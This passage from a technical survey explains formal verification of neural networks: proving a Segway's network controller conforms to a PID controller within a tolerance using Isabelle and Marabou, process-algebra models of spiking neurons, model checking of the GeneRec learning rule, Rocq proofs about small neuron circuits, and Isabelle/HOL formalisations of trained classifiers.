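Every controller of this kind fits the same pattern with a longer or shorter list of events.

The pattern for a network has more waiting states, because each node's result is an event. Attala and colleagues define the pattern with a function, `layeroutput(l,n,in)`, which gives the trace up to and including the result of node n in layer l. While inputs are missing, the network must be ready for the next one. Once it has them all, it must always be ready to produce the next result. The pericondition expresses this by requiring that, for some node, the trace so far is that node's `layeroutput` without its last event, and that the network does not refuse that event. The postcondition gives the complete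 trace.

For the example network from the earlier sections and the input (0.8, 0.3), the complete trace is

```
⟨layerRes.0.1.0.8, layerRes.0.2.0.3, layerRes.1.1.0.5, layerRes.2.1.0.5⟩
```

After two events, the network must offer `layerRes.1.1.0.5`, and after three, it must offer `layerRes.2.1.0.5`. The precondition is true for every network because a finite number of additions and multiplications always terminates.

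The pattern lists the nodes in a fixed order because Attala used algebraic laws to derive it from the sequential version of the network. It therefore depends on the sequential and parallel versions being equivalent.

Comparing this contract with AnglePID's requires hiding the internal events and renaming the others. The theory of reactive contracts had no general hiding operator, so Attala defined a hiding operator for contracts of this pattern. The resulting contract has the same form as the AnglePID contract above, with the network's function $N$ in place of $F$.

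### Refinement with a tolerance

Plain refinement fails. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the specification requires `out.0.5`, but the network offers `out.0.4925` and refuses `out.0.5`. More training might shrink this gap but would rarely close it for all inputs.

Conformance loosens the specification first and then applies ordinary refinement. In the definition that Attala and colleagues gave in 2025, a controller $N$ conforms to a controller $C$ with tolerance ε on a set of channels $tc$ when

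$$\mathrm{Approx}(\varepsilon, tc, C) \;\sqsubseteq\; N$$

The symbol ⊑ means that the right side refines the left. For each value that $C$ communicates on the chosen channels, $\mathrm{Approx}$ also allows any value up to ε away. With ε = 0.01 on `out`, the loosened AnglePID may output anything from 0.49 to 0.51 for the input (0.5, 0.5), so the network's output of 0.4925 is allowed. The tolerance applies only to these values, so a network that required its second input first or sometimes produced no output would fail with any ε.

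The implementation must be free to choose the output value. If the loosened specification required it to accept every value between 0.49 and 0.51, a network that produces a single value would fail because it would refuse the others. The more elaborate definition in the 2023 paper by Attala and colleagues handles this explicitly by comparing the sets of events that the specification and the implementation accept, and requiring the output events to match to within ε.

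### Putting the network into the robot

If $Q$ refines $P$, and $R$ conforms to $Q$ with tolerance ε, then $R$ conforms to $P$ with the same ε. Under the 2025 definition, this holds because loosening both $P$ and $Q$ preserves the refinement between them, so $\mathrm{Approx}(P) \sqsubseteq \mathrm{Approx}(Q) \sqsubseteq R$.

The Segway proof required this result because the original model had no separate controller to replace. BalanceSTM called AnglePID as an operation, the way a program calls a subroutine. Attala therefore built a second model in which AnglePID is a separate controller that exchanges messages with BalanceSTM, and showed that the two models refine each other. Attala then replaced AnglePID with the network.

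Attala points out that conformance is not transitive and that one therefore can't use it to compare networks with each other. With ε = 0.085, for example, an output of 0.58 conforms to 0.50 and 0.66 conforms to 0.58, but 0.66 does not conform to 0.50 because they differ by 0.16. After retraining a network, an engineer would have to prove again that it conforms to the original controller, rather than to the previous network.

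Attala also warns that conformance is not compositional in general, meaning that a system may not conform even if one of its parts does. Consider a program that brakes when the controller's output is at least 0.5 and coasts otherwise. It brakes on AnglePID's output of 0.5 but coasts on the network's 0.4925, and no numerical tolerance relates those two events. The Segway doesn't have this problem because BalanceSTM never tests the network's output. It branches on the tilt angle, on counters and on flags that record which messages have arrived, and it only adds the output to the motor speeds. An error of at most ε in the network's output therefore causes an error of at most ε in each motor speed. If the software multiplied the output by 3, the error could reach 3ε.

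Both controllers start each cycle afresh, so errors can't build up in the software from one cycle to the next. This lets Attala and colleagues prove conformance for a single cycle and conclude that it holds for the endless run.

Attala and colleagues proved that, in the original software, both motor speeds equal the tilt angle times $P$ when $P$ is non-zero, the other PID constants are zero and the tilt is within the recoverable range. They note that conformance gives the same result for the version with the network, up to the tolerance. This requires a conformance proof for the same constants. The property sets $D$ to zero, but the trained network's output also depends on the rate of turn. If the tilt stays the same and the rate of turn goes through its whole range, the network's normalised output changes by almost 0.1. The controller's output doesn't change, so conformance can't hold with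 a tolerance below about 0.049.

Because contracts record refusals, replacing AnglePID with the network also preserves freedom from deadlock. The network accepts inputs when AnglePID would, and it always offers an output. The only additional requirement is that the receiving software accepts any value on the output channel, as BalanceSTM does. Someone must still prove separately that the rest of the software can't deadlock by itself.

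### From traces to one inequality

The central theorem removes the processes from the problem. Take a network with the contract pattern above and a controller that reads all its inputs, produces all its outputs and repeats. Let $p$ be the relation between the controller's inputs $x$ and its permitted outputs $y$. According to the theorem, which Attala and colleagues state for any number of inputs and outputs, the network conforms to the controller with tolerance ε if

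$$\forall x\; \forall y.\;\; p(x, y) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall i.\; |N_i(x) - y_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where $N_i(x)$ is the network's $i$-th output after normalising the inputs and converting the result back.

The two contracts differ only in their output values. Both preconditions are true. Both periconditions describe waiting for the same inputs in the same order, then offering outputs in the same order. Both postconditions describe a finished cycle with the same channels. If you match the contracts line by line, each line about inputs holds automatically, and each line about outputs reduces to whether two numbers are within ε of each other. Attala carries out this reduction over many pages in the thesis appendix, separately for the pericondition and the postcondition, so later users only need to prove the inequality.

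The relation $p$ can permit several outputs for one input, but the theorem is of little use in that case. The inequality requires the network's output to be close to every permitted output, although refinement only requires it to be close to one. For example, if a specification permits any output from 0 to 1, the network's output would have to be within ε of both 0 and 1, which is impossible for an ε below ½. AnglePID permits exactly one output for each input, so the condition is $|N(x) - F(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for all $x$.

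### Dividing the inputs into boxes

Someone could prove this inequality in Isabelle for a network with two nodes, but 300 nodes would create a huge number of cases, so the York team used Marabou. The team had compared it with 13 other tools, and it was twice as fast on a collection of the team's own properties.

Attala and colleagues ask Marabou about fixed limits: can an input from this region produce an output above or below this number? The value $F(x)$ is different at every point, so they divide the inputs into boxes and use constants on each box. This works if $F$ is monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. Let $a$ be the corner of a box where all inputs are lowest and $b$ the corner where all are highest. Then $F(a) \le F(x) \le F(b)$ everywhere in the box. Suppose the network satisfies

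$$F(b) - \varepsilon \;\le\; N(x) \;\le\; F(a) + \varepsilon$$

throughout the box. Then $N(x) \le F(a) + \varepsilon \le F(x) + \varepsilon$, and $N(x) \ge F(b) - \varepsilon \ge F(x) - \varepsilon$. So the network is within ε of the controller at every point, and Marabou only has to search for an input that breaks one of the two limits.

One example is the box where both inputs lie between 0.50 and 0.51, with $F = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and ε = 0.085. Since $F(a) = 0.50$ and $F(b) = 0.51$, Marabou searches for an output below 0.425 or above 0.585. The network's outputs on this box range from 0.4925 to 0.5026, so there is no counterexample and the box is verified.

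The boxes must be small enough that the lower limit doesn't exceed the upper one, so $F$ can vary by at most 2ε across a box. In practice it must vary by less, because even a perfect copy of $F$ takes both the values $F(a)$ and $F(b)$, which fit between the limits only if they differ by no more than ε. In general, if the network's true error never exceeds $e$ and $F$ never varies by more than $V$ on a box, every query succeeds if ε is at least $e + V$. With $F = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$, the largest error is 0.0154, at the input (0, 1). Boxes with sides of 0.01 give $V = 0.01$, so they would be enough to prove any tolerance from about 0.026 upwards.

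For the actual controller, Attala and colleagues report ε = 0.085, using 100 intervals and inputs between 0 and 1. This is 8.5% of the normalised output range, or about 1 volt for the 0 to 12 volt motor in the earlier normalisation example. A smaller ε may also hold, because Marabou only checks whether a given ε holds and doesn't search for the smallest one. The team thinks the robot's needs should determine ε anyway.

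If a query fails, Marabou returns the input responsible, which can then serve as training data. However, the network may still be within ε of $F$ at that input, because the limits on a box are stricter than the inequality they stand for. Evaluating $F$ there before retraining shows whether this is the case. If it is, a smaller box fixes the problem.

For a linear $F$, the boxes should not be necessary, because the condition $y - Px_1 - Dx_2 \ge \varepsilon$ is a linear inequality. A constraint solver that splits each ReLU into its two cases can handle it just like $y > 1$ in the first section. One query for each direction of error would then cover the whole square and prove the true bound without the extra $V$. Boxes are worth using when $F$ is monotone but nonlinear.

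### Checking the printed conditions

The York team printed the conditions for Marabou three times, and the versions differ. In the notation above:

| Version | Low outputs excluded | High outputs excluded | What follows for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 paper, Attala and colleagues | $N \le F(a) - \varepsilon$ | $N \ge F(b) + \varepsilon$ | less than $\varepsilon + V$ |
| Thesis, Attala | $N \le F(a) - \varepsilon$ | $N \ge F(a) + \varepsilon$ | less than $\varepsilon + V$ |
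| 2025 paper, Attala and colleagues | $N \le F(b) - \varepsilon - \delta$ | $N \ge F(a) + \varepsilon + \delta$ | less than $\varepsilon + \delta$ |

The 2023 version has the corners reversed. On the box from 0.50 to 0.51, it excludes only outputs of at most 0.415 or at least 0.595, so a network that returned 0.59 at (0.5, 0.5) would pass despite an error of 0.09. The thesis has the same problem on the low side only, but its derivation ends with the 2023 corners, so the difference between the two looks like a copying error. The 2025 version has the corners the argument needs, and the reported ε of 0.085 comes from that version.

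The two earlier versions also use $c$ for both the number of intervals and their width, and they omit the brackets that make $D$ multiply the whole second coordinate. Running the query would expose either mistake, so they probably appear only in the printed text.

The number of queries is a more serious problem. In 2023 there was one query for every pair of intervals, $(c+1) \times (c+1)$ in all. In 2025 Attala and colleagues divide the range of every input into 100 intervals, but describe only one query per interval. If this means that both inputs always lie in the same interval, the queries cover only the 100 boxes along the diagonal of the input square, which is 1% of its area. The check would then miss errors as gross as a network confusing the tilt with the rate of turn. A network with these two inputs swapped would pass all 100 queries, because swapping the inputs leaves each box on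 the diagonal unchanged.

The team may well have gone through all 10,000 pairs and described this loosely, since the index in the formula for AnglePIDANN runs over the two inputs and each input $x_i$ has its own interval. The repository *robochart ann components* contains the Marabou files for comparing AnglePIDANN with AnglePID, which should show which boxes an earlier version of the check covered. The network is so small that anyone who knows $P$ and $D$ can also verify the claim directly, because the error is linear on each side of the output ReLU and its extremes therefore lie at the corners of two polygons.

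The queries use a constant δ = $10^{-6}$ because Marabou accepts "at least" but not "more than". The 2025 definition allows an error of exactly ε, so a violation is an error of more than ε, which the team encoded as "at least ε + δ". With ε = 0.085, the queries therefore prove only that the error is below 0.085001. The extra millionth makes no difference to a Segway, but the team could have avoided it by querying for errors of at least ε, which would rule out slightly more than the definition requires. Attala's thesis did not need δ because it required the error to be less than ε, so a violation was an error of at least ε.

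### What people still do by hand

Attala and colleagues built IsaCircus, an encoding of Circus in Isabelle, to carry models from the diagram editor into the prover. Each action in IsaCircus has a type that records which events and which variables it can use. The generated text looks much like the process definitions in the previous section. The complete route from a diagram to a proof is partly automatic:

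| Step | How it happens |
|---|---|
| Restructure the model until a suitable controller stands alone | an engineer, justified by refinement |
| Check the diagram and generate the IsaCircus text | RoboTool, automatically |
| Turn the text into reactive contracts | by hand, with automation in progress |
| Reduce conformance to a bound on the error | a general theorem |
| Choose ε and the boxes, and show that $F$ is monotone | an engineer |
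| Answer the queries | Marabou, automatically |
| Use the answers in Isabelle | on trust |

The last step is the weakest part of the proof, because a bug in Marabou could lead to a false theorem about the robot. Marabou can produce certificates for its answers, and the team proposes that Isabelle reconstruct proofs from them, but no one has built this connection yet. The proof also assumes that the manual translation into contracts is correct and that the robot's floating-point arithmetic stays close to the real numbers it uses.

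Most of the difficult reasoning has to be done only once. The team formalised conformance and proved its main properties in Isabelle, and the theorem that reduces conformance to an inequality doesn't depend on the number of layers or nodes. An engineer verifying a second robot with the same kind of controller would have to write the contracts and run the queries, but wouldn't have to reason about traces and refusals again.

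### Which controllers qualify

The theorem covers controllers that read all their inputs, then produce all their outputs, repeat this cycle forever, and store nothing between cycles. A PID controller with an integral term doesn't qualify, because it has to store the accumulated error. One can store this error outside the controller and feed it in as another input, but then the network's output no longer depends only on fresh sensor readings, and small errors could build up from cycle to cycle.

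Using Marabou also requires the inputs to be bounded and $F$ to be monotone. Bounded inputs restrict a robot little, because its sensors have limited ranges. If $F$ falls as one input rises, one can swap the ends of the interval for that input. The interval ends don't give the bounds for a controller that turns left for some distances to an obstacle and right for others, so one would have to find its highest and lowest values on each box in another way.

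It is harder to judge whether the method would work for larger networks. AnglePIDANN has five trained numbers, while the smallest network in the earlier table of competition results has 275. Solvers can handle much larger networks, so the individual queries are unlikely to be the bottleneck. The number of boxes is a bigger concern because it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Attala mentions that one could train a single network to replace all three of the Segway's controllers, which have five inputs between them. With 100 intervals for each input, verifying that network would take ten billion queries. Model checking had the same problem in the previous section, although here each box at least covers all the real numbers inside it.

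Finally, conformance compares two controllers' outputs for the same sensor readings. On two real robots the readings would soon differ, because a slightly different motor speed leads to a slightly different tilt. The proof covers the software but not the robot's motion. Attala and colleagues contrast their approach with hybrid automata, the dominant technique for systems of this type, which put the physics, the hardware and the software into a single model. A proof about the robot's balance could still build on theirs. In the notation of the first section, "within 0.085 of $F$ on all inputs" is a reasonable candidate for the condition $\psi$ on the network alone. One would still have to prove that every controller that close to $F$ keeps the Segway upright.

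## Process models of neurons that fire over time

The York team could reduce a network to one function because the Segway's controllers keep no state between cycles. Biological neurons do keep state, so whether one fires depends on earlier input. They communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that are practically identical, so what matters is when a spike arrives. Incoming spikes raise or lower a neuron's electrical potential, which leaks away in between. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the potential resets.

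### One leaky neuron in Pann

Colvin (2013), in *Modeling Neural Networks using Process Algebras*, describes a process algebra for such neurons, and Colvin (2016), in *Modelling and analysing neural networks using a hybrid process algebra*, presents it under the name Pann. It combines the communication of CSP with ideas from Hybrid χ, a process algebra for systems in which physical quantities change continuously between events. A simple leaky neuron looks like this in Pann:

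```
Leaky = vars {v ↦ 0} •
          (  v̇ = −0.693 v
          ‖  (in? ; v := v + 0.6)*
          ‖  ([v ≥ 0.8] ; fire! ; v := 0)*  )
```

The keyword `vars` makes the potential v local, so no process outside the neuron can read or change it. Three processes run in parallel inside the neuron. The first, the differential equation, never finishes and halves v every millisecond. The second waits for an incoming spike, adds 0.6 to v and starts again. The third waits until v is at least 0.8, fires and resets v to 0. Events take no time, and time passes equally for every process.

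Two incoming spikes make this neuron fire only if they are close enough together:

| Time since the first spike | Second spike after 1 ms | Second spike after 2 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | v = 0.6 | v = 0.6 |
| 1 ms | v = 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, fires, resets to 0 | v = 0.3 |
| 2 ms | v = 0 | v = 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75, does not fire |

With delays written as numbers, the traces are ⟨in, 1, in, fire⟩ and ⟨in, 2, in⟩. Unlike any process in the York model, the third process here tests a value, so the weights affect which events occur. If each spike added 0.7 instead of 0.6, the neuron would fire in the right-hand column too.

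The definition needs one more operator because it doesn't force the neuron to fire as soon as v reaches 0.9. The neuron could let 0.17 ms pass, by which time v would be below 0.8 again and the spike would never happen. Pann's operator `pr`, placed around the whole system, lets time pass only when no event is possible.

### A published network of 1,000 neurons

Colvin used the language to formalise a model by Eugene Izhikevich, the polychronisation model, which has 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons. Each neuron sends spikes to 100 others, and a spike from an excitatory neuron takes between 1 and 20 ms to arrive. The potential $v$ follows

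$$\dot v = 0.04v^2 + 5v + 140 - u + I, \qquad \dot u = A(0.2v - u)$$

where $I$ is the incoming current, $u$ is a slower variable that makes it harder to fire again soon, and $A$ is 0.02 for excitatory neurons and 0.1 for inhibitory ones. At rest, $v = -70$ and $u = -14$. With $u$ held at that value and no current, the first equation becomes $\dot v = 0.04(v + 70)(v + 55)$. Below −55 the potential sinks back to −70, and above −55 it rises faster and faster until it reaches 30, when the neuron fires.

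An arriving spike adds the connection's weight, at most 10, to $I$ for 1 ms. In Colvin's sample trace, two spikes of maximum weight raise the potential to about −60 and then −50, and the neuron fires 3 ms later. Solving the equations for two such pulses in direct succession gives potentials of −62 and −53 and also a delay of about 3 ms, so the trace is a fair approximation, although it leaves out the travel time. One spike alone would not raise the potential to −55.

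The connections are processes too, with their own variables. A connection tends to strengthen if the receiving neuron fires soon after a spike arrives, and to weaken if the spike arrives just after the neuron has fired. A neuron may fire again while its previous spike is still travelling, so Pann has a form of repetition that starts a new parallel copy of a process for each spike. The network has 100,000 connections and is far larger than any in the York work.

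The model was hard to write down exactly. Some details became clear to Colvin only after many readings of the original text, its equations and a page of simulation code. The code also advanced in steps of 1 ms, although the model describes continuous time.

The 2013 version explains the model through example traces, which Colvin derives from the rules of the language. In 2016, Colvin proved general properties of Pann and showed that its process model of a feedforward network is equivalent to the usual one-line formula. This equivalence supports the York approach, but feedforward networks are where process models are least necessary. Colvin calls describing them this way something of an overkill.

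The most interesting behaviour of Izhikevich's network is collective. In simulations, the number of neurons firing rises and falls in rhythms like those in recordings of brain activity. Proving by refinement that the network produces these rhythms would first require specifying them. Colvin doubts whether such abstract specifications are possible, or even desirable, for real neural networks.

### A learning rule that forgets

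Model checkers can analyse changing networks automatically if the networks are small. Bowman and Su, in *Cognition, Concurrency Theory and Reverberations in the Brain*, used a model checker to study the Generalised Recirculation algorithm, or GeneRec. GeneRec lets the output layer influence the hidden layer through ordinary feedback connections. This is more biologically plausible than backpropagation, which sends errors backwards through the network, against the direction in which neurons transmit signals. Bowman and Su suspected from experience that a network trained with GeneRec could forget what it had learned while still training on the same examples.

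Simulation could not show whether the network would retain what it had learned, because every simulation stops at some point and the network might forget afterwards. The model therefore represents each neuron as an automaton that reads its inputs, updates its activation, sends it on and adjusts its weights. The model checker SPIN then analyses the resulting system. A system with finitely many states must eventually repeat a state, so SPIN can check properties of unlimited training by examining loops.

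The task was XOR, in which the network must output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network succeeded when every output was within 0.5 of its target. Bowman and Su checked whether the network ever succeeds during training (eventuality), whether it always succeeds again later (recurrence), and whether it eventually succeeds and never fails again (stability).

| Algorithm | Range of starting weights | Eventuality | Recurrence | Stability |
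|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0–0.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Backpropagation | 0.6–1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Backpropagation, network with feedback | 0–1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GeneRec | 0–0.2 | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| GeneRec | 0.2–1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Recurrence without stability means that GeneRec endlessly learns XOR, forgets it and learns it again. This confirms the suspicion for the cases checked, which no number of simulations could have done. The percentages are less informative because they come from random samples of starting weights, and each check covers only one starting point. The activation function was also very steep, and GeneRec became more stable when Bowman and Su made the function shallower.

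### Do neural components keep their behaviour?

Bowman and Su also raise a more general objection to treating parts of a neural network as processes. In a process calculus, a component keeps its behaviour wherever it is used. A protocol that sends a message and waits for an acknowledgement still does so inside a larger system, and if the surroundings make it deadlock, the cause is the interaction. Engineers rely on this consistency to build large systems one part at a time.

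Bowman and Su's counterexample has two units, X and Z, that inhibit each other. With constant inputs, the unit with the stronger input wins by becoming active and suppressing the other. Passing the component's outputs to a second component, A, does not change this behaviour. But when A's outputs return as inhibition to X and Z, the first component no longer reliably produces a winner. Increasing the negative biases in A restores the original behaviour. Because changing one component can alter how another behaves, Bowman and Su conclude that building a large neural model part by part is likely to be extremely difficult, as each addition may require refitting all the parameters.

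The listed parameters make the repair less surprising. A unit in A receives an input of at most 6, and the new bias is −10. Its activation therefore never exceeds 0.00001, so the repair in effect disconnects the feedback.

One can also argue that X and Z still obey the same equations and respond to any given sequence of inputs exactly as before. The feedback changed only their inputs, which were no longer constant. Bowman and Su excuse the deadlocked protocol on the same grounds. A process model of X and Z that covered all possible inputs would remain valid inside the larger network, as refinement requires, but it would be hardly simpler than the equations. "Picks a winner" is a useful summary, but it holds only for steady inputs. So the objection is right about summaries of this kind, but not about process models in general.

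The layered semantics of a trained ReLU network avoids the difficulty because signals only move forwards and the weights are fixed, so each layer always computes the same function. The robot's motors do create a feedback loop by changing the tilt that the network reads next, but the conformance proof covers every input in the range, including those affected by the network's earlier outputs.

### Small spiking circuits in Rocq

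A group in Nice and Ottawa studies archetypes, which are circuits of a few neurons that recur in larger networks. *On the use of formal methods to model and verify neuronal archetypes* (De Maria, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to verify them. One uses a model checker on circuits described in Lustre, a language for systems that react in discrete time steps, and the other uses the theorem prover Rocq. *Computational Logic for Biomedicine and Neurosciences* (2020) reports four properties proved in Rocq. *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq* (Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general model and many more proofs.

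Their neuron has a threshold $\tau > 0$, a leak factor $r$ between 0 and 1, and a weight $w_i$ between −1 and 1 for each input $x_i$, which is 1 for a spike and 0 otherwise. The potential at step $t$ is

$$p(t) = \begin{cases} \sum_i w_i x_i(t) & \text{if } p(t-1) \ge \tau \\ \sum_i w_i x_i(t) + r\,p(t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the neuron fires when $p(t) \ge \tau$. With $w = 0.6$, $r = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.8$ and steps of 1 ms, this gives the same numbers as the Pann neuron above. All quantities are rational, so the proofs need neither real numbers nor rounding.

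Bahrami and colleagues prove that a neuron with only inhibitory inputs never fires, however many inputs it has. For a neuron with a single input of weight $w$, they prove three more properties:

- If $w \ge \tau$, the output repeats the input one step later.
- If $w < \tau$, the neuron never fires in two consecutive steps. After firing, it starts again from zero, and one spike adds only $w$.
- The neuron never fires more often than it receives spikes.

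These hold for every input sequence and all admissible values of the parameters. The proofs use induction on the length of the sequence.

The team uses these results to prove properties of six of its seven archetypes. In a series of neurons whose weights all reach their thresholds, the $n$-th neuron repeats the input $n$ steps later. Two neurons that excite each other with sufficiently large weights never fire if no spike arrives. After a single spike they fire alternately forever, and after two spikes in a row both fire forever. The current input can be zero in all three cases, so the circuit's behavior cannot be described as a function of the current input alone.

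In a negative loop, the first neuron excites the second, which inhibits the first. Bowman and Su's feedback has this structure as well, although their units have graded activations instead of spikes. Let $a$ be the first neuron's weight for the external input and $-b$ its weight for the inhibition. With a constant input of 1, and with $a$ and the weight into the second neuron both reaching their thresholds, the first neuron alternates between two steps of firing and two of silence if

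$$a - b \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (1 + r)(a - b) < \tau$$

With $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.5$, $r = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.8$, the first neuron fires at steps 1 and 2. Inhibition then reduces its potential to 0.4 at step 3 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 at step 4, so it does not fire. By step 5 the second neuron has stopped, and the first fires again. If $r$ were 1, the potential at step 4 would be exactly 0.8 and the pattern would break. Bahrami and colleagues also prove a separate theorem for $a = b$, but that case already satisfies both conditions.

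The last circuit has two neurons that inhibit each other, as X and Z do. Both receive a constant input of 1. If the first neuron's input outweighs the inhibition by at least that neuron's threshold, and the second's input is enough to make it fire when uninhibited but doesn't outweigh the inhibition, then the first fires at every step and the second fires only once.

### What the theorem prover could state

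For the same kind of circuit, the model checker Kind 2 finds proofs automatically, but only for given ranges of the parameters. According to Bahrami and colleagues, it also could not handle inputs of arbitrary length. This limit probably comes from how they posed the problem, because Kind 2 can prove some properties for unlimited time by induction. The number of neurons is a firmer limit, because a Lustre program describes a circuit of one fixed size, whereas a single Rocq theorem covers series of any length. However, the Rocq proofs required people to find the conditions on the weights and write the inductions.

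Researchers have already used model checkers on archetypes coupled together, while Bahrami and colleagues are still working on composition in Rocq. We can use Bowman and Su's objection to predict which theorems will carry over. The theorem that a neuron repeats its input one step later holds for every input, so it still applies when the input comes from another neuron, and the proof for the series applies it repeatedly. The theorems about the negative loop and the two competing neurons assume a constant input, which another circuit will often not supply.

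## Trained networks as functions in Isabelle/HOL and Rocq

A trained feedforward network keeps no state between inputs, so a theorem prover can treat it as a function. Bahrami and colleagues proved theorems about circuits with any admissible weights, but a trained network's weights are known, and we usually want to know how the network behaves with those weights. Brucker and Stell (2023) addressed this question in *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* with a network that recognises digits on a dot-matrix display.

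The motive for this work is certification. The railway standard BS EN 50128 and the security standard Common Criteria require a formal specification at their highest assurance levels. The usual tools are designed for program code that people can read, but a trained network is only a table of numbers.

### A graph of neurons or a list of layers

The proofs are in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle developments. The accompanying document, *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026), presents two models.

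The first model is a directed graph, as in textbooks. In the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory NN_Digraph*, a neuron has an activation function, a bias, a learning rate and a number that identifies it, and an edge has a weight, a source and a target. No edge may lead from a neuron to itself, and no two edges may connect the same pair in the same direction. Every edge must also lead from a lower number to a higher one. Brucker and Stell note that this last rule isn't strictly necessary, but it makes it easier to prove that computing an output terminates. The example network becomes:

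```
In 1    In 2    Neuron 3 (relu, bias 0)    Neuron 4 (relu, bias 1)    Out 5
1 → 3, weight 1     2 → 3, weight −1     3 → 4, weight −1     4 → 5, weight 1
```

The second model is a list of layers, as in the machine learning library TensorFlow:

```
In:     2 values
Dense:  weights [1, −1], bias 0, relu
Dense:  weights [−1],    bias 1, relu
Out:    1 value
```

Here the activation function takes the results of a whole layer at once. This suits softmax, which needs all of a layer's results to turn them into probabilities.

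The layer model comes in two variants. One uses lists and runs faster, and Brucker and Stell recommend it for verifying a particular network. The other uses vectors and matrices, which suit general theorems because Isabelle already has a library of facts about them. Brucker and Stell prove that the two variants compute the same outputs, and that the graph model agrees with the layer model on networks that both can represent.

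### Importing a trained network

TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow, saves a network as a text file that describes the layers and a binary file that stores the weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The new Isabelle command `import_TensorFlow` reads both files and defines the network as a constant in the logic. It also automatically proves that the result is well formed, for example that each layer's weights fit the number of values the layer receives. The importer supports only fully connected layers.

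This doesn't prove that the constant matches the files, because the program that reads them is outside the logic. Brucker and Stell therefore also import test inputs with the outputs that TensorFlow computed for them. For one network, they prove that Isabelle's outputs are within 0.000001 of TensorFlow's on all these inputs. This is good evidence that the import is faithful, but it covers only the tested inputs.

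Converting the weights has caused trouble. In November 2025, in a message titled *AFP entry Neural_Networks*, Paulson (2025) told Isabelle's developers that the entry was "badly broken". One of its proofs compared a construction generated by the importer with one written out explicitly, and the two were no longer identical. In the same thread, Lammich (2025) quotes Brucker, who suspected the conversion of a floating-point number to decimal notation. Apart from a missing zero, the digits Brucker gives match a bias in one of the examples, the compass network. This network has nine inputs, a layer of three nodes and an output layer of four, with 46 weights and biases in total. A 32-bit float stores the bias as 0.0070820772089…, and in the April 2026 document the value is 7,082,077/10⁹, or 0.007082077.

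The difference is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, too small to affect any application, but strictly speaking the theorems are about a network with slightly different weights from the exported one. The attempt to prove exact equality failed at once, whereas comparing outputs with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would probably have missed the problem.

### A classifier for images of four pixels

*Theory Grid_Layers*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, describes a network that classifies greyscale images of 2 × 2 pixels as showing a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. It has four inputs between 0 (white) and 1 (black), 16 hidden nodes and one output for each class. There are 131 weights and biases in total, with one bias for each hidden and output node. The hidden nodes use the binary step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise.

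The main lemma in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Grid_Layers_Matrix* is a closed form, a single formula that gives the network's output without mentioning layers. If we read the pixels row by row as $p_1$ to $p_4$, the formula first computes

$$s = 2p_1 + 4p_2 + 8p_3 + 16p_4$$

and the output depends only on where $s$ lies:

| Value of s | Output |
|---|---|
| above 5 and at most 7, or above 23 and at most 25 | horizontal line |
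| above 9 and at most 11, or above 19 and at most 21 | vertical line |
| anything else | no line |

When every pixel is black or white, $s$ is a different even number for each of the 16 possible images. The two horizontal lines give 6 and 24, and the two vertical lines give 10 and 20. The lemma is therefore the kind of readable specification that the certification standards require.

Several theorems follow from it. The network produces an output exactly when the input has four values. One of the three outputs is then 1 and the others are 0, so the classification is never ambiguous, even for inputs outside the range from 0 to 1.

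Four more theorems cover noise. If both pixels in the top row are at least 0.96 and both in the bottom row are at most 0.04, the output is always "horizontal line". A hand calculation confirms this. The smallest possible $s$ is 2 × 0.96 + 4 × 0.96 = 5.76, and the largest is 2 + 4 + 8 × 0.04 + 16 × 0.04 = 6.96, so $s$ stays between 5 and 7. The same tolerance holds for a line in the bottom row. For the left column the tolerance is 0.05, and for the right column the black pixels may fall by up to 0.04 and the white ones may rise by up to 0.1.

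These figures are close to the best possible. For a horizontal line, the exact limit is 1/24, or about 0.0417. For the left column, a noise level of 0.05 can bring $s$ to exactly 11, the last value that still counts as a vertical line.

The formula also shows how fragile the network is. An image with a black pixel at the top right and a 7% grey one below it has $s$ = 4 + 16 × 0.07 = 5.12. The network classifies it as a horizontal line, although the image doesn't contain one. Brucker and Stell give a similar example, in which an upper right pixel of 0.05 leads to a false horizontal line. That example can't come from the network in the proofs if the other three pixels are pure black or white, because a change of 0.05 in one pixel moves $s$ by at most 0.8, and $s$ would have to move by more than 1 to get from an even number past the next odd threshold. The example may belong to an earlier version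 of the network.

Brucker and Stell say they trained the network in TensorFlow, but someone probably chose or rounded its weights by hand. The weights are round numbers, and backpropagation could not have adjusted the hidden ones because the step function is flat everywhere except at its jump. The theorems are no less valid, but a network trained in the usual way would have a much less readable closed form.

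### How Isabelle proves the theorems

The proof of the closed form begins with `auto`, which combines Isabelle's simplifier with basic logical reasoning. Here, `auto` replaces the network's name with its definition and separates inputs of length four from all others. The `normalization` command then does as much of the arithmetic as it can with unknown pixel values, and `simp`, which runs the simplifier alone, deals with the remaining conditions on matrix sizes.

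Each noise theorem has a one-line proof. `simp` substitutes the closed form for the network, `normalization` simplifies the result, and `argo`, a small built-in solver for linear arithmetic, proves the remaining inequalities. Someone first had to write down the closed form, but with it available, these proofs are almost as automatic as a query to a neural network solver.

Isabelle's kernel doesn't check the steps of `normalization`. To save time, the command translates the formula into a program, runs it and reads back the result, which Isabelle accepts without a derivation. Users must therefore also trust the translation and the programming system. Brucker and Stell let the user choose how the import commands carry out proofs. The `safe` mode evaluates with the simplifier, whose steps the kernel can check. The default uses the same mechanism as `normalization`, and the image classifier's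 import uses `eval`, which runs compiled code.

In a second version of the noise theorems, `simp` is enough for the proofs, but they use a closed form that Brucker and Stell proved with `normalization`, so the theorems still depend on the larger trusted base.

### Activation functions with exponentials

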